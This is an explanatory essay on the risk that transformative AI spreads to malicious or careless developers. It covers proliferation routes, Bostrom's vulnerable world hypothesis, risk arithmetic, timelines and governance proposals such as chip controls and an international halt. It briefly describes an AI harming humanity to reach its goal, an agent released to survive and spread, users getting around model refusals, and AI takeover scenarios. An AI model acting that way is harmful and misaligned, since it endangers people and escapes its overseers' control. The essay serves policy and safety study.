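# The spread of transformative AI to irresponsible developers: how the risk is framed, and whether governance or technical work can reduce it

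## What the risk is and how it has been described

The spread of transformative AI to irresponsible developers is a problem in AI safety and AI governance. Even if a few careful organisations learn to build very powerful AI and keep it under control, other groups may build similar systems a little later, steal them, or download them. Some of those groups will want to do harm or will take too little care. Researchers disagree about how soon this could happen, whom to worry about, and how much of the remedy lies in engineering and how much in law and policy.

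### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. AI that could automate most research would qualify.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them using huge amounts of data. Training frontier models, the most capable at a given time, is slow and very expensive, but copying the finished weights is quick and cheap. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and can modify it with a little more training. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", somewhat loosely, since the developer may withhold the training data and much of the code.

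Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) treats it as one of three ingredients of powerful AI, alongside algorithms and data. Governments can monitor compute more easily than the other two because advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, while people can share an algorithm in conversation.

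Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio gives an example of failure in which someone asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity. It does so because people are the main obstacle to the goal and the instructions did not clearly define harm.

Proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, is the spread of an AI capability to more actors. *AI governance challenges part 3*, by Bengüsü Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, defines it as rapid spread through free access, leaks or theft. That definition leaves out groups that develop the capability themselves, who are the hardest to stop.

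### Malicious and careless developers

The phrases "irresponsible developer" and "rogue actor" are used for two different dangers without distinguishing them. One is that a malicious developer asks an AI for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and the AI obeys. The other is that a careless developer wants something ordinary, such as profit or a military edge, but has an AI that does harm by not obeying, because the developer skipped the precautions or never knew of them.

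Bengio discusses both malicious and careless developers. He argues that once a recipe for a catastrophically dangerous AI is public, one or a few people with genocidal aims are enough to cause a catastrophe. People driven by hatred, delusion or revenge already exist, and they are held back mostly by a lack of means. His careless developers are armies preparing for cyberwar and companies competing for market share, which give their systems more autonomy because more autonomous systems perform better. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter published two years later in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, worried mainly about careless developers. He argued that few people would press a button they knew would cause a catastrophe, but many might press it if they felt sure it did something else. In his view, ignorance of how to build a safe AI is not deadly in itself, provided the builders know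 they are ignorant.

Progress on alignment reduces one of these dangers but increases the other. A cheap and reliable method for making an AI do what its developer intends would make a careless developer who adopted it much less dangerous, but it would make a malicious developer more dangerous, because their AI would be less likely to misread instructions.

However, people also use "alignment" in a broader sense. Bengio sometimes writes of AI that is aligned with human rights and values, regardless of who gives the orders. Such an AI would refuse to help a terrorist, and companies try to achieve something similar when they train their models to refuse harmful requests. Whether this helps depends largely on who holds the weights. If the model runs only on the company's computers, a malicious person is a customer, and the company decides what the model should refuse. Someone with a copy of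 the weights can retrain the model and in effect become its developer. Even customers can sometimes get around a model's restrictions, and Bengio points out that ChatGPT's users found ways to do so within a few months.

Careless developers would not automatically adopt a solution to alignment. They would have to hear of it, believe they need it, and accept any added expense, delay or loss of performance (the "alignment tax"). Bengio notes that even if researchers knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas, it would still be unclear how to stop other people from building unsafe versions.

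Some cases fall into more than one category. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a person who deliberately releases an autonomous AI with orders to survive and spread. The motive is malicious, but the result is an AI that nobody controls. An early attempt, an agent called ChaosGPT, achieved nothing. A careless developer can also let a malicious one obtain its AI, through weak security or a hasty release. So it helps to ask separately, for any scenario, whether the person means harm and whether the AI does as it is told.

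### Who counts as irresponsible

Writers differ on who counts as an irresponsible developer. Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their leading example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm if AI supplied the expertise the cult lacked. The case is good evidence that people with such aims exist and will act on them, but it is weaker evidence about the danger from AI, because going from sarin to an engineered pandemic is an extrapolation.

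Holden Karnofsky, who has written on what a careful developer should do once it has powerful AI, is concerned with "incautious" projects, whose leaders don't intend to cause a catastrophe. Bengio's title uses "rogue" to describe the AI itself. Two authors can therefore both call for action against rogue AI and mean quite different things.

Rival states are the most contested candidates for the label "irresponsible". CFG observes that competition between the United States and China heavily influences discussion of how to secure advanced models, and in that setting it is easy to treat the other government as the irresponsible party. Hendrycks and colleagues put rival powers in a separate category because a large state has data centres and much else to lose, so threats can deter it, whereas the only way to deal with a terrorist group is to deny it the means. They also argue that all nations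 share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. That interest is the basis for cooperation, which would not survive if each power classed the other as irresponsible.

The label of irresponsible developer could also apply to a government that thinks of itself as responsible. In a race, officials in any country may accept a serious chance of losing control of their own AI rather than fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments could come to tolerate a risk of ten per cent or more. They compare this with the standard of the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

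### Four routes of spread

A capability can spread to new developers through release, leak, distillation or independent development. The examples below of the first three come from CFG, and the figure for independent development comes from Kembery.

| Route | How it works | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The developer publishes the weights. | Nvidia released StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, in 2019. Fake social media accounts with such faces came to light the same year. |
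| Theft or leak | Someone copies or passes on the weights without permission. | Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week users had posted them on several websites. |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so as to copy its abilities. | In March 2023 Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by training LLaMA further on text from an OpenAI model. They spent less than $600. |
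| Independent development | Another group trains a comparable model for itself. | Better algorithms make this cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019 the computation needed for one standard level of image recognition fell by a factor of 44. |

Spread of this kind is very hard to undo. The Stanford team took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on the web. CFG notes that once weights are in circulation, people can keep copies offline on any number of devices, and tracing them all is practically impossible.

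Independent development differs from the other routes because the leading developer cannot prevent it by tightening its own security or limiting what it publishes. Carelessness also matters most on this route, because a group that trains a model from scratch has only the precautions it adds itself. A person who downloads or steals a model gets one that already has its original developer's safety training, though a malicious person will want to remove it.

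### From a joke to a hypothesis

The general worry is older than the current generation of AI. Yudkowsky's chapter is a common reference for the joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The joke plays on Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the growing number of transistors on a chip, and is known as "Moore's Law for Mad Science", as in the title of Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*. Its point is that technical progress keeps enlarging the set of people who could cause a catastrophe, even if nobody's intentions get worse. It is a poor forecast, though, because intelligence is seldom the only thing a would-be destroyer lacks. Materials, money and willing helpers are also hard to come by.

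In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates the risk by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made every dismissed physicist wonder why, and the ingredients would have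 been in every house. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that bombs are hard to make.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

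- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups on their territory from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake.
- Human motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Malicious developers belong to what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". The danger they pose depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how much damage one use does. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation probably would not last long if the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time.

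Careless developers fit less neatly into Bostrom's scheme. His category for accidents covers technologies with a hidden risk, whose users go ahead believing that the benefits outweigh the costs. It includes only cases in which they would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. A developer who sees the danger but proceeds for fear that a rival will get there first falls under bad incentives instead. Research can correct a mistaken developer by showing that the system is unsafe, but it does little for a developer under competitive pressure, who needs some assurance about what the rival will do.

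Bostrom considers four possible responses: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He regards a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would achieve little against malice. He suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for some technologies a single remaining person is enough. That leaves policing and global governance. He imagines policing in which everyone wears a device around the neck that streams video and sound for AI to analyse. A government with that power could abuse it terribly. Bostrom acknowledges serious objections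 and leaves them for others to weigh. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes the problem of irresponsible developers almost exactly, though only in passing. He writes that greater caution by the first developer of a risky technology could help, but only if "an onrush of incautious actors" does not follow, or if the world has found some other protection in the meantime.

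### Technical work, governance and mixtures of the two

Kembery uses the political scientist Allan Dafoe's definition of AI governance as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. A governance measure therefore changes what people are allowed to do or have reason to do, as with export controls on chips or a company's rule against publishing certain weights. Technical work changes what a system does. It includes alignment research, training a model to refuse harmful requests, and fixing flaws in the network where a developer stores its weights.

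Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction between "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, and "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and keep changing as people try to solve them. Under malicious use, for instance, training models to refuse is tame, while coordinating nonproliferation among countries is wicked. They conclude that managing AI risk is not primarily a technical challenge. But their distinction does not quite match the division between engineering and policy, because engineers would have to do much of the work on some of the problems they call wicked, such as testing AI systems for unknown failures and steering a population of AIs that rapidly improve one another.

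Many proposals combine governance and technical work, and neither has much effect alone. The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of compute used to train a model as a trigger for extra scrutiny. Such a rule needs a technical measure that tracks danger reasonably well and a regulator to act on the result. Chip tracking also needs both parts. Engineers can write firmware that reports where an AI chip is, but the reports can't help stop smuggling unless an authority reads them and can respond. Without the firmware, that authority has to rely on shipping documents and inspections to find out where the chips went.

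## How the danger depends on the number of capable developers and on timelines

Bostrom's hypothesis depends heavily on how many people could use a destructive technology. In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts applied this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bergal described scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI.

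### Many builders before a safe design

Bergal thought these scenarios particularly likely under four conditions:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits progress more than compute does. What holds people back is then a missing idea, and once somebody finds it, people with modest means can use it.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
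- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, either because their security is bad or because other people will go as far as extortion to get it. Nobody then holds much of a lead.

Bergal extrapolated from machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the progress but smaller teams followed closely with far fewer resources. Researchers expected to publish, and a secretive employer risked losing recruits.

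The condition about software does not fit the present frontier well. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind frontier models, which few organisations can afford. But the condition may later hold for any fixed level of ability. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. After some years, smaller groups would be able to train an AGI that only a giant company could train at first, even if the giants stayed far ahead.

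Bergal also mentioned a scenario in which someone builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world from the unsafe AGI that others build soon after.

In the discussion below the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objected that a few people would be able to build AGI before thousands could, and that those first few would already have changed everything by then. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, guessed that each actor capable of building AGI might have about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. That number isn't based on data, but it is convenient for calculating how much the number of builders matters.

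### The arithmetic

Suppose that *n* builders can make a dangerous AI and that each has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. If their failures are independent, the probability that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Risk per builder (*p*) | 10 builders | 50 builders | 100 builders | 500 builders |
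|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |

If each builder has Shah's 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten builders pose a serious danger and 500 make catastrophe almost certain. With 100 builders, the total risk is 63 per cent, and halving either the risk per builder (*p*) or the number of builders (*n*) reduces it to about 39 per cent. The two changes have nearly the same effect because, when *p* is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on *p* times *n*.

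Safety work lowers *p*, because it makes each builder less likely to lose control of a system. Restrictions on chips, weights or knowledge lower *n*. The formula gives no general reason to prefer one to the other, so the choice depends on which number people can reduce further with the same resources. A purely technical solution would be very demanding if there were many builders. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, each builder's risk would have to be about 1 in 2,000 with 100 builders, and about 1 in 10,000 with 500.

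People had already applied this arithmetic to other technologies. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of 500 people with access to a "doomsday button", each with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. Civilisation would then have a 99 per cent chance of collapsing each decade, although nobody wants it to and the 500 are a minute fraction of ten billion people. The article concludes that if such technologies become widely accessible, error could be a greater threat than terrorism.

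Shah's guess has no time limit, but the risk accumulates over time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses *E* for the number of entities able to end civilisation and *P* for each one's yearly probability of doing so. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *y*, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. Because the chance of survival depends on *E* multiplied by *y*, ten people who have the means for fifty years pose the same total risk as fifty people who have them for ten years.

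Sotos estimated *E* for a future biological weapon by counting people who had published on genetic techniques, and found about 180,000 with five or more papers in eight years. With that many capable people, a median survival time of even a century requires each person's yearly probability of ending civilisation to be about 1 in 26 million. The count is a crude proxy, because publishing on genetics takes far less ability than making and spreading a civilisation-ending organism. Sotos defines *E* to include only people with the "full stack" of abilities, including delivery, and puts the present number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

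### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Builders' failures are unlikely to be independent. AI developers read the same papers, train similar networks and borrow one another's safety methods, so a flaw in one system probably exists in others. Suppose alignment is either easy, so that nobody fails, or hard, so that each builder has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average *p* is still 1 per cent, but the total risk from 100 builders is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if failures were independent. For 500 builders it is 50 per cent, compared with 99. Past a certain point, extra builders add little risk, because the outcome depends on whether alignment is hard. Research that established this early would be valuable even if it left *p* unchanged, because governments would know whether they had to restrict anyone.

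The formula also assumes that every developer is equally careful. The first groups to build AGI will probably be large companies or governments with safety staff and much to lose, while the hundredth may be a small firm in a hurry. But a latecomer can copy precautions that the leaders have tested and published, if it can afford them. So *p* could rise or fall as more developers become able to build AGI. But Sotos points out that, for a given average risk, civilisation is less likely to survive when the risk varies between actors. The extreme case is a single capable member of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", with a *p* of 1.

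The danger grows with the number of capable developers even when all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want the common good and can each take some step alone, such as releasing a model. If each follows their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone. Suppose releasing a certain model would be harmful, and each of 20 developers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 64 per cent.

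Adding builders may change how the existing ones behave, so *p* may depend on *n*. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers while competing for a commercial prize. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger. With more rivals, it bears a smaller part and has more competitors to beat. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan assumes that, for any given research effort, the industry's total hazard stays the same as laboratories join, so the whole increase comes from faster racing.

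These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75 per cent. The mechanism has exceptions. If every laboratory adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

The same model suggests that better safety methods reduce risk by less than one would expect. When Gan made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories had kept their original speed. But they used part of the gain to race faster, and the risk fell only to 66 per cent. A rule that held their speed constant would have kept the whole benefit.

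Safety research may not lower *p* for malicious builders, since a more obedient AI serves them too. Suppose 95 builders are careless, with a 1 per cent risk each, and five are malicious, with a 10 per cent risk each. The total risk is 77 per cent. If researchers solved alignment completely and all 95 careless builders adopted the solution, a 41 per cent risk would remain. Reducing it further would require denying the five malicious builders the means to build AI, deterring them, or defending against whatever they make. Sotos treats good defences as lowering *E*, because a person whose weapon no longer works can no longer end civilisation.

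Kokotajlo objects to a different assumption, that all *n* builders get to build their AI. If one of the first ten uses its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, *n* never reaches 100, and at a risk of 1 per cent per builder the total risk stays below 10 per cent. In Bergal's related scenario, the early builder cannot stop the others. Which scenario is more realistic depends on how far ahead the early builders are when others arrive.

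### Counting the builders

Nobody has counted how many organisations could build transformative AI, since it is not yet clear what that takes. A rough substitute is Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many AI models will exceed certain levels of training compute. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and two with more than 10^26. Extrapolating from data for 2017 to 2023, they expect 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above the higher one, with more models added each year than the year before.

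By contrast, Kumar and Manning expect no strong trend in the number of models near the frontier, with about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. So the growth of *n* depends on what makes an AI dangerous. If a system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the number of developers who can make one will keep growing. If it is dangerous only when it is close to the best, because defenders with better systems can handle anything weaker, the number could stay fairly small.

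The figures count models rather than developers, so they overstate *n* when one company releases several. They also leave out everyone who downloads a finished model and modifies it, which understates *n*.

### Longer and shorter timelines

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI exists. A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of dates, so a person with "short timelines" may still think a late arrival quite possible. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, and Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" became earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029.

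With longer timelines, compute gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, so more people can build a given system when it first becomes possible or soon afterwards. Longer timelines also allow more alignment research, more capable regulators, and better defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks. With shorter timelines, only a few organisations can build transformative AI, but everyone has had little time to prepare. Waiting therefore tends to raise *n*, the number of builders, and may lower *p*, the risk from each. If *n* doubles during the extra years while research halves *p*, the total risk barely falls.

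The effect of slower progress also depends on the kind of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in the world, and it builds up over time. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more powerful system whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how far developers advance, however long they take. The risk that one of many holders misuses a capability is a state hazard, so slower progress adds to it unless the extra time also produces protection. A first attempt at superintelligence is mostly a step hazard, so the case for taking more time is stronger, provided people use the time to learn.

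### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most detailed comparison of timelines is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Most of the progress after that comes from better software, as AI rapidly improves AI in an "intelligence explosion". Governments and most industries have adopted little AI by then, and no binding international agreement exists. In the 2035 scenario, other companies, a government project or China may have taken the lead, and AI about as capable as that of early 2026 has had about a decade to spread through the economy.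 In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after AI automates research is probably slower than in the earlier scenarios, which leaves more time to use controlled, human-level AI workers.

Two contributors, listed as Mia and Will, then estimated how well the future would go at each date, assuming AI does not take over. Each multiplied four probabilities to get a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a near-best future.

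| Estimate (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting score | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

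Both contributors score 2035 highest. (Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.) Their estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of three to five at every date, mainly because Will thinks good enough values are much less common than Mia does.

The spread of AI to malicious people has little influence on these scores. It enters mainly through the row for other catastrophes, mostly war and bioweapons, which changes by only two or three percentage points over 18 years. A later date gives the world more time to build safeguards against bioweapons, but it also adds more "person-years" in which somebody could make one, which is the same quantity as Sotos's *E* × *y*. The big differences come from politics. The risk of a tiny group seizing power lowers the score for 2027, and the growing influence of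 authoritarian governments, especially China's, lowers the score for 2045.

The table leaves out most of the risk from careless developers, because every figure in it assumes that nobody loses control of an AI that then takes over. Forethought discusses the risk of AI takeover separately and thinks it is lower on longer timelines, because more people and money will have gone into preventing it and progress will probably be slower at the critical time. But it also says that today's AI systems may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing, an advantage that a later kind of AI may not share.

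Forethought also asks whether it is good for AI at the current frontier level to spread widely before an intelligence explosion. Wider use could improve government decisions and strengthen defences against disease, but it could also flood public debate with misinformation and let more people develop bioweapons. Forethought "weakly" expects the net effect to be positive. That judgement is about the AI of early 2026 and may not hold for systems that can do most research on their own.

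Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the contributors describe several of their numbers as guesses. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Preventing an AI takeover in 2035 would be worth 29 per cent more than in 2027 by Mia's figures and 54 per cent more by Will's. They suggest that an experienced researcher who can start at once may reduce the risk in the 2027 scenario by enough to outweigh that difference, while a funder with a lot of money may do better by aiming at about 2035.

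A widely discussed 2022 comparison of AI governance strategies separated those suited to AGI arriving before 2030 from those suited to a later arrival. If AGI arrived before 2030, it gave an 85 per cent chance that the developer would be one of the fewer than 15 organisations already trying to build it. It considered national policy unlikely to have strong effects in time, so it recommended working on safety culture and internal rules inside those companies. After 2030, more than 50 companies and some governments might be trying to build AGI, and it would make more sense to build up the safety field, including in China, and to coordinate with states. Critics replied that companies seldom adopt expensive precautions until a government makes them. The EU's AI Act did arrive sooner than the comparison's advice might suggest, but the comparison counted a policy's effect as strong only if it was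 on the scale of forcing developers to isolate their most advanced models during training.

### Timelines and speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate much of AI research and AI that far surpasses people. It could be slow or fast whenever it begins, but its speed and date are probably related. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower for two reasons. First, developers will probably automate software research before chip design or chip production, and improvements in software feed back on themselves faster than improvements in either of those. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, takeoff will start later and also proceed more slowly.

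The number of builders can depend more on the speed of takeoff than on its date. In the takeoff that Gan models, progress accelerates so much that an 18-month takeoff reaches its halfway point only after about 15 months. A rival exactly six months behind on the same path would have covered about 30 per cent of the distance when the leader finished, compared with two thirds if progress were steady. A fast takeoff therefore turns a lead of a few months into a large gap in power, and Kokotajlo's few early builders may well decide what happens to everyone else. In a slow takeoff, many others can reach a dangerous level while the leaders are still only slightly ahead. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario about conflict between several powerful AIs, also treats takeoff speed as more important than timelines, and expects a similar course of events in 2030 or 2035.

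### How a ban could let hardware accumulate

If shorter timelines leave too little time to prepare, an obvious response is to stop or slow AI development. A common objection to a temporary ban is "hardware overhang". *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates it with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban. Once governments lifted all restrictions, developers could immediately train systems with far more compute than before, and capabilities would grow extremely fast until they caught up with the old trend. The ban would have lengthened timelines but made the takeoff faster.

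The post looks for other technologies that jumped in this way after a restriction and finds none. A reader then suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. Total tonnage does seem to have jumped this way for the United States, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. This is weak evidence in either direction, because few technologies depend as directly as AI does on an input that keeps getting cheaper for other reasons. A ban might also slow the chip industry by removing some of its best customers, although companies would still buy chips to run their existing models.

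A recent version of the objection concerns Plan A, the course of action recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have lasted a year without a deal would take two weeks (25 times faster) if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day (about 600 times faster) if it collapsed in 2040.

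During the pause, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might go first. Forethought thinks the seriousness of this problem depends on how dangerous development would be without a deal. If extinction is nearly certain anyway, risking a faster explosion adds little danger, but if the risk is 10 per cent, a faster explosion could make things much worse.

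Growing compute also makes a pause harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country that is six months behind when both sides stop, and then secretly resumes. In an illustrative calculation with compute doubling every six months, the country needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a violation would detect it before the country caught up if the cheating began at the start, but not if it began a year later.

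The same hardware could make development safer if developers kept to agreed limits. In Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It spends the rest on safety research. This depends on someone being able to enforce the limits, because the laboratory could otherwise use all of its compute to go faster.

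Forethought suggests the reverse of Plan A: ban new chip factories and additional compute, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Less hardware would then be available if the agreement failed. But software leaks to secret projects much more easily than hardware does, and every improvement reduces the compute such a project needs. For the same reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats algorithmic progress as a threat to any limit on hardware. If the compute needed to train a system fell threefold each year, after ten years it would be about one 59,000th of the original amount. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting hardware first, because governments could add compute later if needed, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they had built.

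## The case for keeping capable AI out of irresponsible hands

Limits on chips and on software research can both keep down the number of people able to build dangerous AI. Supporters argue that safety research alone isn't enough, because it makes a malicious developer's AI more obedient and a careless developer may never use it. They disagree about whom to exclude. Some would deny dangerous AI to terrorists and pariah states while the great powers keep theirs. Others would stop everyone, including the most careful companies, from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it.

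### Deterring states and denying terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues would deny capable AI only to terrorists and pariah states. They expect the great powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A government that saw a rival nearing a decisive advantage could ruin the rival's training runs with a covert cyberattack or, if that failed, destroy its data centres. This threat would not work on terrorists because they have no data centres.

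For terrorists they propose three kinds of control, which they adapt from the handling of weapons of mass destruction:

- Compute security protects chips. Governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material, with ownership records, inspections, cameras in data centres and checks that obsolete chips have really gone out of use.
- Information security protects the weights of the most capable models from outside thieves and disloyal employees.
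- AI security covers models that customers can use but not download. The developer detects and refuses malicious requests, as companies that synthesise DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens.

A group without chips cannot train or run a large model, and a group without the weights has to train its own. A group with only a customer account has to get past the model's refusals. Publishing the weights would defeat both information security and AI security, since anyone could download the model without stealing it and train away its refusals. So the strategy works only if developers don't release the weights of models above some level of danger.

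Hendrycks and colleagues would protect model weights against terrorists and insiders first. They consider security that could withstand a superpower's spies much harder to achieve and much less important. Their strategy even requires security to be limited. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments can deter each other by sabotage only if security is strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for a rival state to see the work and disrupt it. Developers would have to keep security within that range while AI was changing both attack and defence.

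Rival governments could agree to controls that keep AI chips from terrorists without trusting each other much. The United States is safer if Russia knows where its own fissile material is, because lost plutonium could reach someone who would use it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same is true of AI chips. Each government would keep its own AI and guard against groups it already regards as enemies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore separate these controls from those that hold back a rival state, which the rival has no reason to support. The same location-reporting firmware could serve both purposes, though, so a Chinese government that accepted it would want some assurance about how the United States would use the data.

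### An internationally enforced halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that focused on technical alignment research until 2023 and has since turned to policy. They compare four courses the world might take. In the "light-touch" course, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In a "US national project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. "Threat of sabotage" resembles the mutual deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Barnett and Scher favour the fourth course, an "off switch" followed by a halt. Countries would build the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI anywhere, then stop it for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

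| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. They rate the risk of misuse as low on every course except the light-touch one, so someone who worries only about terrorists would have little reason to prefer a halt over a national project. The case for a halt depends on the risks of war and of losing control of AI.

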